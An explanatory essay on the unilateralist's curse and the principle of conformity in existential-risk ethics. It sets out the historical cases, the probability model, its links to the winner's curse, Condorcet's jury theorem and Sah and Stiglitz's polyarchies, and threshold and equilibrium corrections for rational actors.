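# The Unilateralist's Curse as a Norm of Restraint in Existential-Risk Ethics

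## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any member can take a consequential step alone and each relies only on her own estimate of its value. Even if everyone means well, the member who acts is the one who thinks best of the step, so the most optimistic opinion determines the outcome for the whole group. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the argument its standard form and proposed a moral norm in reply, the principle of conformity, under which people in this position hold back or defer to the group.

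The argument applies even to small matters, such as one guest's decision to give away a surprise party. It matters most where a mistake could be irreversible, which is why it is relevant to the ethics of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition in *The Precipice* (2020). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

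### How one opinion comes to decide

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, illustrates the curse in its guide *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. Ten people each estimate the value of a risky project that would in fact do harm. Their estimates are right on average, but some are too low and others too high. If all ten had to agree before anyone could start, their errors would largely cancel. But if each can start alone, the project goes ahead even when nine refuse, because the person who overestimates its value most can still start it. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose error is big enough for this to happen. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the prize (the winner's curse).

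A good project will almost certainly go ahead even if a few over-cautious people pass it up, because again one person is enough to take it on. So even when each individual is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a project's value, the group errs toward acting.

A unilateralist situation is one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the others think. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the initiative's value, meaning its contribution to the common good, does not depend on who undertakes it. If nine of ten people refuse to undertake a project, their refusals bear on the tenth person's choice because all ten are judging the same thing. If she had some skill that made the project safe only in her hands, the others' doubts would be much less relevant to her choice.

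The word "spoil" in that definition covers the spoiler case, in which any one member can block an initiative and good initiatives fail too often. The most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome, rather than the most optimistic one as in the ordinary case. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which Hel, goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything alive and dead will weep for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr remains in the underworld. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes plainly serve national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, as when the United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements on the ground that the text would hinder peace talks.

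The unilateralist's curse can arise even if everyone is unselfish and no one is biased towards optimism or action. It can also arise when the action is reversible. The curse is milder in that case, but people still waste effort undoing the action, they may notice the damage late, and two groups can end up repeatedly reversing each other's actions.

### The founding cases

Bostrom and colleagues open with invented examples. In one, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant that travels through the air. Publishing the discovery would help people preparing defences, but also people seeking a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the result at a conference, and the details spread. In another, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen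 decide against it. The twentieth judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

In both stories, a large majority considered the step and rejected it, but their judgement made no difference to what happened because one actor could take the step alone. Neither story settles whether that actor was right, and the twentieth nation does get the cooling it wanted.

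Bostrom and colleagues use the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of a case that did go wrong. The country had virtually no wild rabbits before 1859, though plenty of people could have introduced them. That year Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide a touch of home and some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large stretches of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a clear instance of a bad outcome from one man's decision. It fits the curse in its pure form less clearly, because Austin was thinking of his own sport at least as much as the common good, and it is hard to know whether the others who might have brought in rabbits had considered the idea and rejected it or had never thought of it.

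The two nuclear cases fit the pattern better, but their moral is less certain. Until the late 1970s, Bostrom and colleagues write, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy fed the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. They pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon, but judged that the benefit of breaking the secrecy outweighed that risk. The case also shows how hard it can be to count the people who are able to act, since a count of the governments known to hold the secret would have missed the magazine.

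In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments. He first decided to tell no one, and others plausibly did the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with thereby setting off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb project, having concluded that he had overrated the German threat and underrated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. By his own later account, then, he had overestimated the value of acting, which is the error the unilateralist's curse makes likely in whoever acts first.

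Bostrom and colleagues write that it is perhaps too soon to say whether *The Progressive* or Rotblat was mistaken to act, though their article appeared seventy-seven years after Rotblat's decision. If the value of an initiative can remain unclear for that long, the people considering one can hardly expect to know beforehand whether it is worthwhile, and the curse operates under this uncertainty. The uncertainty also limits what such cases can prove. A few examples chosen to illustrate the structure of the curse cannot show how often groups fall into it or how much harm results.

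Some kinds of work routinely produce unilateralist situations. Several newsrooms may hold the same sensitive document or the name of an uncharged suspect, and the public learns of it as soon as one editor decides that the public interest outweighs the risk. Gene drives are a technique for making an altered gene pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring, and one laboratory acting alone could release the altered organism or merely publish the method.

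The name is slightly older than the well-known article. Stuart Armstrong used it in the title of a 2012 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) circulated the main argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper of the same institute. It included the examples of the rabbits and *The Progressive* but not the example of Rotblat. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the finished version in January 2016.

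### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule for anyone who is in a unilateralist situation and acting out of concern for the common good: "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative". That likelihood should fall to the level that would be expected, before the outcome is known, to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone in such situations adopts it, the curse no longer produces too many initiatives or, in spoiler cases, too few.

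The principle asks people to lower the likelihood that they act unilaterally, but not necessarily to zero. A group in which nobody ever acted would lose every good initiative along with the bad ones, so the principle allows a person to go ahead on strong enough grounds. It applies equally to blocking, so a lone holdout complies by giving way. Someone inclined to act alone can comply by talking the matter through with the others, discounting her own estimate because it is probably the highest, or keeping her opinion and letting the group decide.

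### Why existential risk calls for restraint

People usually learn to stop acting too often by living through the results, as Australians did with rabbits. Ord worries that humanity now has the power to destroy itself but lacks the coordination and foresight to avoid "mistakes from which we could never recover", and nobody could learn from a mistake of that kind. Higher stakes make the curse more harmful, but not more likely. If everyone's estimates and errors grew a thousandfold, the same person would still act, but the loss would be a thousand times larger, and if it were permanent, no later decision could repair it. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggested building institutions that make unilateralist situations rarer, especially in matters of global significance.

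80,000 Hours expects accidental harm to be concentrated in young fields where it is hard to tell whether a project is succeeding and experts have not reached a consensus. It considers work on reducing extinction risk more hazardous in this respect than work on global health, and suggests that policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the most hazardous work it recommends. Where feedback is this poor, honest and informed people will disagree widely about whether a project helps, and the most favourable estimate will be further from the truth.

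A belief in enormous stakes brings a second danger. Someone who thinks the whole human future depends on her success may feel permitted to ignore ordinary scruples. Ord warns in *The Precipice* that when something immensely important is at stake and others drag their feet, "people feel licensed to do whatever it takes to succeed". 80,000 Hours likewise tells readers that as they gain influence they may feel tempted to do something seriously harmful or dishonest for the greater good, and that doing so is almost never a good idea.

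Either of these dangers can occur without the other. Under the curse, the person who acts has probably misjudged what the step will do. The sense of licence would be a fault even in someone who judged the step accurately, if she lied or injured people to get her way. Ord's list of things not to do has a separate entry for each, one against taking irreversible actions unilaterally and one against acting without integrity.

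### From argument to advice

In a short entry on unilateral action, Ord writes that some countermeasures, such as radical geoengineering or publishing the smallpox genome, could leave humanity worse off, so people should "be wary of the unilateralist's curse". He limits the original argument to irreversible steps, but makes it stricter for those steps. The principle of conformity lowers the likelihood of acting unilaterally, whereas the heading of Ord's entry is a plain "don't". The sentence beneath the heading is softer, recommending wariness without indicating how much.

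80,000 Hours offers more of a procedure. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel (2018) wrote the first version of its guide, and the current one retells the story of the HIV variant, then gives instructions headed "Don't be a unilateralist". It advises readers to run a project past other informed people in the field, try to reach a shared view of its value, and drop it if a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm. If colleagues merely find the project unpromising, that is little reason to stop.

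That test is stricter than the one the same guide gives a few pages earlier, which says people can lift the curse by refraining when most of their field would disagree. A majority test is neutral between action and inaction, but a rule that lets a minority stop a project is biased towards inaction. Over many projects, it would stop good ones too often, as in the spoiler case but with more spoilers. A field might reasonably accept this where the harm is permanent and a cancelled project is only a disappointment. But the reason would be the gravity of the harm, because the curse by itself doesn't justify such a rule.

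Both sets of advice address a reader who wants to do good and is willing to check herself. 80,000 Hours concedes that cautious people, who need its warnings least, are the most likely to heed them. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critic of the argument observes that people in the critic's online community cite the curse especially when they want to keep someone else from acting. Neither pattern guarantees that the norm reaches those who could do the most damage. A laboratory might contemplate a pivotal act, a single large action, probably with powerful AI, to prevent others from causing an AI catastrophe. An individual might decide that an approaching disaster entitles him to use force. A government might present an issue as a threat to survival so that the public will accept measures outside normal politics, a practice scholars call securitization. Which of these actors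 does the principle of conformity restrain, and from what?

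## Why do independent, well-meaning actors act too often?

Bostrom and colleagues describe a unilateralist situation with a small mathematical model, which lets us calculate how quickly the risk of a mistake grows with the number of people able to make it.

### The model

Let V be the true value of the initiative, positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. Each actor is naive, meaning she acts whenever her own estimate is above zero.

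Take a harmful initiative with V = −1. An actor goes wrong only if her error is greater than +1, since anything smaller leaves her estimate at or below zero. More generally, she refrains whenever her error is no greater than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, then F(−V) is the probability that one actor refrains. Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N refrain is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one person acts, so the probability that the initiative goes ahead is

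P = 1 − F(−V)^N

To get numbers out of this, we need to know how large the errors are. Bostrom and colleagues use a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Overestimates are then as likely as underestimates, and about two thirds of all errors lie between −1 and +1. For an initiative with V = −1, a single actor refrains 84.1% of the time and acts by mistake 15.9% of the time. With two actors the risk is 29.2%, with four it is 49.9%, with five 57.8% and with ten 82.2%. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% at four actors. The formula puts four just below, so five is the smallest group that is more likely than not to go wrong.)

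Each member of the group of ten is as good a judge as the single actor was, with the same 15.9% chance of a bad enough mistake, but there are now ten chances for one to happen. The most favourable estimate also tends to rise with group size. A single actor's error is zero on average, but the largest of five errors averages 1.16 and the largest of ten averages 1.54. So when V = −1, the highest of five estimates is typically a little above zero, which is enough for someone to act.

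The risk depends on how large the harm is compared with the spread of the actors' errors. If the five actors' errors were twice as widely spread, the risk would rise from 57.8% to 84.2%, and if they were half as widely spread, it would fall to 10.9%. With the original spread, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the five will go ahead with an initiative worth −0.1, but little is lost. For an initiative worth −3, the chance is less than 1%. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is greatest when V is close to −1, where the harm is about as large as a typical error. It would therefore be rare for any of five well-meaning people to take a catastrophic step unless their errors were also enormous, as they might be where nobody has relevant experience.

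In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the risk always approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case, no actor can make a big enough mistake to act, and the risk is zero for a group of any size. The normal distribution has no upper limit, so the model's implications for very large groups depend on how often people make extremely large errors, which is much harder to know than how often they make ordinary ones.

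### Why good initiatives suffer little

The same formula applies to good initiatives. If V = +1, a single actor wrongly refrains 15.9% of the time. But a group of five fails to act only if all five underestimate the initiative's value by at least 1, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

In spoiler cases, where any one member can veto an initiative, the bias reverses and groups act too rarely. Five people who must all agree will reject a moderately good initiative worth +1 with a probability of 57.8%, but they will approve a harmful one worth −1 only about once in ten thousand cases.

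### The winner's curse

Bostrom and colleagues took the structure of their argument from auction theory. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described what they called the winner's curse. As a book excerpt in Fortune (2025) explains, engineers had noticed that when their company won the drilling rights to a site, it usually found less oil than it expected. The company won the sites where it had bid the most, and it had bid the most where its geologists were particularly optimistic. According to UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020), the true amount of oil was probably closer to the average estimate.

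In *Anomalies*, the economist Richard Thaler (1988) suggests that teachers reproduce this in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins to their students. He predicts that the average bid will be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but that the winning bid will be above it. Similarly, a group subject to the unilateralist's curse can be too cautious on the whole and still contain someone who is too optimistic. If that person can act alone, the others' caution will not prevent the action.

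The comparison with auctions is close but not exact. Bidders want the prize for themselves, whereas the actors in the model care about the common good. An auction also normally has a winner, who pays a price that depends on the bids, whereas in the model it matters only whether the highest estimate is above zero. The unilateralist's curse is also harder to notice. An oil company that overpays bears the loss itself and can look back over its disappointing fields. When someone acts alone on behalf of everyone, most of the loss may fall on people who would have refused, and she may never make the same kind of decision again.

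Both curses also depend on people taking their own estimates at face value. Thaler points out that the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, since they would lower their bids to allow for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much informal discussion of the unilateralist's curse overlooks this condition. The figures above describe actors who take their estimates at face value. Actors who correct for the curse do better, though they still make mistakes.

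### Condorcet's jury theorem

Larger groups make worse decisions in this model, yet people often trust large groups to decide well. The classic argument for trusting them is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than a typical member, and its verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows.

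The actors in the model meet these conditions. When V = −1, each has an 84.1% chance of correctly judging the initiative harmful. If five of them voted, a majority would wrongly approve it only 3.1% of the time. If they averaged their estimates, which takes into account how good or bad each person thinks the initiative is, the average would be above zero only 1.3% of the time. But if each can act alone on the same estimates, at least one of them will undertake the initiative 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to approach the true value, while the highest estimate moves further above it.

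Here is how five actors with standard normal errors fare under different rules, compared with one actor deciding alone:

| Who decides | A harmful initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | A good initiative (V = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One actor alone | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any one of five | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| A majority of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Condorcet's conditions are stricter than necessary. Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper that later theorists showed that members need only be right more than half the time on average, and that majority voting still works with some correlation between votes.

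### When any one unit can approve a project

Economists studied much the same arithmetic thirty years before the curse was given its standard statement. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how an economy's organisation affects the mistakes made in it, given that everyone who judges a project sometimes errs. They compared a polyarchy, in which several units can each undertake a project independently, with a hierarchy, in which a lower bureau and then a higher one must approve it. A market is roughly a polyarchy, because an inventor turned down by one firm can try another.

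Sah and Stiglitz (1985) calculate in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* that if each unit approves a given project with probability p, a polyarchy of two units accepts it with probability p(2 − p), which is the formula for the curse with N = 2. A two-level hierarchy accepts it with probability p². For the harmful initiative in the earlier example, p is 15.9%, so the polyarchy accepts it 29.2% of the time and the hierarchy 2.5%. A polyarchy accepts more projects, both good and bad, and the probability that it accepts any given project approaches one as it gains units.

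Sah and Stiglitz find that a polyarchy can do better or worse than a hierarchy, depending on the projects that two reviewers disagree about. A polyarchy goes ahead with these projects and a hierarchy doesn't. The polyarchy does better if they are worth having on average. The hierarchy does better when bad projects are common compared with good ones, or when the losses from bad projects are large compared with the gains from good ones.

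Two naive actors can act more often than one without producing worse results. Suppose that initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common. Out of a hundred of each, a single actor would wrongly start about 16 harmful ones and wrongly pass up about 16 good ones. Two naive actors would start about 29 harmful ones but pass up only two or three good ones, so they would make the same number of mistakes in total. With three naive actors, the total rises from about 32 to about 41, and it keeps growing as more are added. In small groups, then, the case for restraint depends heavily on the stakes. Disagreement between two competent judges is a good reason to stop if a mistaken action could cause human extinction and a mistaken refusal would only forgo an ordinary benefit, but not if refusing could be just as disastrous.

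Real organisations usually mix the two forms. Sah and Stiglitz consider a polyarchy made up of small hierarchies, such as a market of firms that each have their own internal review. If five laboratories can each release a result, and all their scientists judge independently, requiring two scientists in a laboratory to approve instead of one lowers the probability that some laboratory releases a result worth −1 from 57.8% to 12.0%. A result worth +1 still comes out 99.8% of the time. Adding more layers in the right arrangement would make the screening as accurate as desired, and Sah and Stiglitz say that only the cost of the reviews prevents this. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes the trade-off for a committee of fixed size, where requiring wider agreement reduces bad approvals only by rejecting more good projects.

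The need for communication also helps explain why unilateralist situations are so common. In the 1985 version of their article on economic systems, they observe that firms in an ordinary polyarchy needn't tell each other which projects they have rejected. If each firm had a veto, it would have to tell the others whenever it used that veto. Anyone can already act in a group that hasn't organised itself, but a veto, a vote or a joint review takes some arranging.

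### What weakens the curse

The figures so far are based on the assumptions that the actors' errors are independent and unbiased, and that anyone who decides to act brings about the result. When these assumptions fail, the action still has a true value that actors can misjudge, and we can work out how the risk changes.

If all the actors rely on the same flawed report and therefore make exactly the same error, they will all be right or all be wrong, so the risk that someone goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 stays at 15.9% however many actors there are. In most real groups, errors are partly shared, and the risk still grows with the size of the group, but more slowly than when errors are independent. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a common source, the risk is about 41% with five actors and 54% with ten, compared with 57.8% and 82.2% for independent errors. In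 the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people in actual cases are likely to have overlapping information and to be unsure how many others could act.

Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also make other people's opinions less useful as a check. If nine colleagues object to a project because they have all read the same article, their objections provide little more evidence than one objection would. Someone who knows the article is wrong has much less reason to defer to them than she would if the nine had reached their conclusions separately.

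Adding voters doesn't correct a bias that everyone shares. Suppose all the actors overestimate an initiative by 1.5 on average, perhaps because their profession teaches them to think well of that kind of work. If its true value is −1, each of them has a 69% chance of favouring it. A majority of five would approve it about 83% of the time, and a larger electorate would approve it even more often, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Bostrom and colleagues therefore claim only that a majority vote tends to reduce bias if individual biases are at least partly independent.

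In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), who had written about the curse in 2012, describes a case that fits this worry. Researchers had given flu viruses new and potentially dangerous properties. When critics challenged them, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviews by scientists with closely aligned priorities, and general arguments about the value of knowledge. These may work well for ordinary research, but another reviewer with the same priorities doesn't provide much of an independent check.

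A shared bias towards pessimism can help. If all five actors underestimate every initiative by 1 on average, at least one of them will start an initiative worth −1 10.9% of the time, and all five will pass up one worth +1 3.1% of the time. Both error rates are lower than a single unbiased actor's, because the actors' caution offsets the group's tendency to act too often. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that the curse can usefully balance pessimism, though they suspect that such cases are rare.

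The curse is also weaker if other people can still stop a project after someone has started it. Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks many institutions already guard against the mistakes it describes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer screening should almost certainly pass it on, even if the screening also flags possible side effects and many competitors are doing similar work. Later stages of development exist largely to find such problems, so her optimism doesn't decide whether patients take the drug. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless, and that probably are. The curse may be a good reason for an entrepreneur to expect to fail, but Armstrong doesn't think it shows that society would be better off if she didn't try.

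Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no protection against it. One case is catastrophes that are very unlikely but extremely harmful. Institutions have little practice in preventing them, and because data are scarce, people must rely on models and can reach very different conclusions. A second is weak regulation, as in the 1920s, when governments were poorly equipped to control pollution. If the designer of leaded petrol misjudged its dangers, nobody was positioned to catch the mistake. A third is new technology that a large company could release to many people at once, before regulators can respond. Writing in 2016, he names future artificial intelligence as a technology that combines all three problems.

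His examples change how one should count the actors in the model. N should include only the people whose decision nobody else can still reverse, who may be far fewer than the people working on the project. A hundred laboratories that can each propose a drug, for example, do not count as a hundred actors if none of them can put it on the market alone.

### Where "too often" has no agreed meaning

In the model, all the actors are estimating the same quantity, the initiative's true value V. Disagreement among them is therefore a sign of error, and the group acts too often in the sense that it undertakes initiatives whose true value is negative. But people also disagree because they want different things. Two governments might agree exactly on how releasing sulfate aerosols would change temperature and rainfall, yet disagree about whether to release them because one cares more about the heat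 and the other about the rain. A version of the formula could still give the probability that somebody acts, but there would be no single V by which to judge whether acting was wrong.

Auction theorists similarly distinguish between common and private values. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), explaining that year's prize in economics, describes a common value as one that is uncertain beforehand but is ultimately the same for everyone, such as the amount of minerals in an area. Robert Wilson analyzed the winner's curse in auctions of this kind. Paul Milgrom extended the theory to include private values, which differ from bidder to bidder. A collector who pays more for a painting than anyone else would because she likes it more does not suffer the winner's curse.

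The comparison is limited because the collector's purchase affects mainly herself, whereas cooling the planet affects everyone. The nations that would rather keep their rainfall could reasonably complain that another nation had imposed its preferences on them. But this complaint is about who has the right to decide, and it doesn't depend on the curse. It would be just as strong if only one nation could act and it had predicted every consequence correctly.

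Whether a disagreement about values falls outside the model may depend on one's view of ethics. If moral questions have right answers and people can misjudge them, a mistaken view of how much rainfall matters is another error in estimating V, and the argument still applies. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues leave open what the common good consists of. They assume that it includes the wellbeing of everyone who matters morally, and they allow that how wellbeing is distributed, or things valuable in themselves, might also count. An outside observer can pick one such standard and conclude that the group acts too often by that standard, but someone who rejects the standard has no reason to accept the conclusion.

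In practice, disagreements usually involve both facts and values. The staff of *The Progressive* and the governments keeping the secret of the hydrogen bomb may have disagreed about how much the article would help other countries build one, and about how much risk is worth taking to give the public a say in nuclear policy. The curse gives the staff a reason to doubt their estimate of how much the article would help, since they were the ones optimistic enough to publish. It gives them no clear reason to change their minds about how much risk is worth taking, if the two sides differed on that only because of their values. One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to ask whether the two sides would still disagree about publishing if they agreed on what it would do.

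### Actors who serve themselves

Selfish actors fall outside the model because they aren't trying to estimate an action's contribution to the common good. For example, a company might sell a product that it correctly expects to make money and harm the public. More such companies would mean more harmful products, but better information wouldn't help. Laws or liability might, since they change what the company stands to gain. Bostrom and colleagues add that a selfish actor can also overestimate her own gain, as the oil companies did, and then she may harm other people without benefiting herself.

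Few people are wholly selfish or wholly altruistic. Armstrong notes that the flu researchers fought to defend their own corner of science, and that in a competitive field they more or less had to. A scientist in that position may sincerely want to serve the public and still overestimate the value of her own work. If most of her colleagues have the same incentive, it affects the group in the same way as any shared bias towards optimism, and adds to the risk that the curse already creates.

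Sincerity is therefore not enough to show that the model applies. The working paper describes hypothetical mafia bosses in a cartel that any of them could destroy by withdrawing. If they believe the cartel serves the common good, they may each see themselves as potential spoilers and stay. The rest of society would be better off if they trusted their own judgement and quarrelled.

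## What does the principle of conformity tell an actor to do?

The principle of conformity sets a target for an actor's likelihood of acting alone but does not specify how to reach it. Actors can share information, individually correct their own estimates, or defer to the group or an institution. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the best method depends on how well the actors can communicate, how sophisticated they are, and which laws and customs already cover the decision.

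Most of these methods work only if the actor notices that she is in a unilateralist situation. She may not, because the others who could have acted may be strangers who considered the step and quietly dropped it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post for advocates of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, recommends asking two questions before starting anything new: how confident one can be that nobody has already had the idea, and, if somebody has, why nobody has acted on it. One possible reason is that they thought it would do harm.

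### Sharing information

The first step is for the actors to share their data and reasoning. They may find that one of them has missed something, and the disagreement may go away. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call fully shared information ideal when it is achievable.

Even without full agreement, criticism from others can make each actor less likely to err, which matters a great deal when any one of them can act. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 10% chance of wrongly endorsing a harmful plan. The chance that all ten refrain is only about 35%. If each organisation asked its own staff and then the other organisations to look for flaws in its plans, and this cut its error rate to 3%, the chance would rise to about 74%. The size of that improvement is invented for the example, but even if it were realistic,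 at least one organisation would still endorse the plan about a quarter of the time.

Talking can also lead to a bargain between people who still disagree. In another of the post's examples, one organisation wants to start a popular movement and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, and both would rather pursue a patient, technocratic approach than see both plans go ahead. They can agree on the patient approach without settling which original plan was better.

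But an actor who talks only until she finds an ally has not consulted the group. Suppose a plan needs two of the ten organisations to start it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that at least two will favour it is still 26%. That is much lower than the 65% chance that at least one will, but agreement between two organisations out of ten is far from a group decision.

Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why this route may be unavailable. Communication takes time and money, and the actors may be unable to identify one another. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all. The scientists with the airborne HIV variant could safely talk among themselves, since they all knew about it already, but they couldn't ask another laboratory whether to publish without revealing what they had found. Joseph Rotblat faced the same problem in 1939.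 He couldn't ask other physicists whether to keep quiet about the chain reaction without telling them about it, so he was already undertaking the initiative when he confided in colleagues.

People also often still disagree after sharing all the evidence they can easily communicate, and the group then needs a way to decide. If it waits for unanimity, any member can block a good initiative, as in the spoiler case. If everyone is free to act once the discussion ends, the most optimistic member still decides, although she may be better informed than before.

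### Correcting one's own estimate

The second route relies on each actor recognizing that she might be wrong. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those updated probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

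In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain the idea behind the theorem, which is that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If I learn that a colleague with the same starting point has reached a lower estimate than mine, she must have evidence that I lack, and I should lower my own. Once we have both finished adjusting, neither of us is more optimistic than the other, and the curse disappears.

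Real groups rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic, and they point out that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for members to learn each other's honest estimates.

But an actor can allow for other people's opinions even if she never hears them. A rational bidder avoids the winner's curse in a similar way, by asking what the prize would be worth given that she had won and bidding accordingly (economists call this bid shading).

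In a unilateralist situation, an actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else undertakes the initiative. This decisive case is the equivalent of winning an auction. She should therefore ask what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had held back. When the others are competent and free to act, their restraint is evidence against it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this should make her. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. Each actor's error is independent and has the same distribution. Each actor proceeds only if her estimate is above some action threshold T, and the best threshold for a group of N is the one that maximises the expected value of what the group does:

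∫ V · f(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here f(V) describes how common initiatives of value V are, and F(T − V) is the probability that one actor's estimate falls below the threshold. The expression in square brackets is therefore the probability that at least one of the N actors proceeds.

The best threshold is zero for a single actor, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four, so a member of a group of four should act only if her estimate is at least about one standard deviation above zero. For five actors, the threshold is about 1.13. If all five use it, at least one of them will undertake an initiative worth −1 about 8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for naive actors. But they will miss an initiative worth +1 about 5% of the time, which naive actors almost never do.

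These thresholds are correct only if every actor knows how values and errors are distributed, that errors are independent, and that the others are using the same threshold. The last condition matters a lot. In a group of two, an actor whose colleague is naive should raise her threshold from 0.54 to about 0.84, because a naive colleague's inaction is stronger evidence against acting. If she knows that her colleague will never act whatever he thinks, his inaction gives her no evidence, and her threshold should fall to zero. So to work out how cautious to be, she has to know how the others decide as well as how many of them could act.

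### An equilibrium for rational actors

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works through the same reasoning in a simpler game, adapted from a study of juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) considered juries that must be unanimous to convict, so any juror can block a conviction. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. Their votes would be evidence of guilt, so a rational juror may vote to convict even if her own impression is that the defendant is innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a unanimity rule can therefore lead to high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

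In the version for unilateralists, each of n scientists can publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and publishing a bad paper is as serious a mistake as withholding a good one. Each scientist has an impression of the paper, called a signal, that is correct with probability p. The signals are independent, and nobody knows what the others think.

Suppose 15 naive scientists each receive a signal that is correct 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable signal initially thinks there is a 75% chance that publication would be good. In the decisive case, however, the other 14 have all stayed silent, which naive scientists do only if their signals are unfavourable. Her favourable signal cancels one of those, and the remaining 13 put the odds at about 1.6 million to one against publication being good, so she should stay silent.

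But if everyone reasons like this, all 15 will stay silent whatever their signals are. Their silence then carries no information about the paper, so each should go back to trusting her own signal and publish, and the argument starts again.

The way out is for each scientist with a favourable signal to publish with some probability a, between zero and one. In equilibrium, a has the value at which the evidence in the decisive case is exactly balanced, so that she has no reason to prefer publishing to staying silent. If publication would be good, each of the other scientists publishes with probability pa, and if it would be bad, each publishes with probability (1 − p)a. Combining the silence of the other n − 1 scientists with her own favourable signal gives

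p(1 − pa)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)a)^(n−1)

If we write r for ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(n−1)), the solution is

a = (1 − r) / (p − (1 − p)r)

With 15 scientists and 75% accuracy, r is about 0.925 and a is about 14.5%, which the post rounds to 15%. When publication would be harmful, each scientist has a 25% chance of a misleadingly favourable signal and then a 14.5% chance of acting on it, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 43%. When publication would be good, the chance that nobody publishes is about 18%.

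Naive scientists would publish the harmful paper 98.7% of the time, so the correction prevents more than half of these mistakes. But the group still does worse than a single scientist deciding alone, who would make each kind of mistake 25% of the time. If good and bad papers are equally common, the 15 rational scientists are wrong about 30% of the time overall. Adding more scientists doesn't help, as the two error rates settle at about 42% and 19%. If the 15 could hold a majority vote, they would make each kind of mistake only 1.7% of the time.

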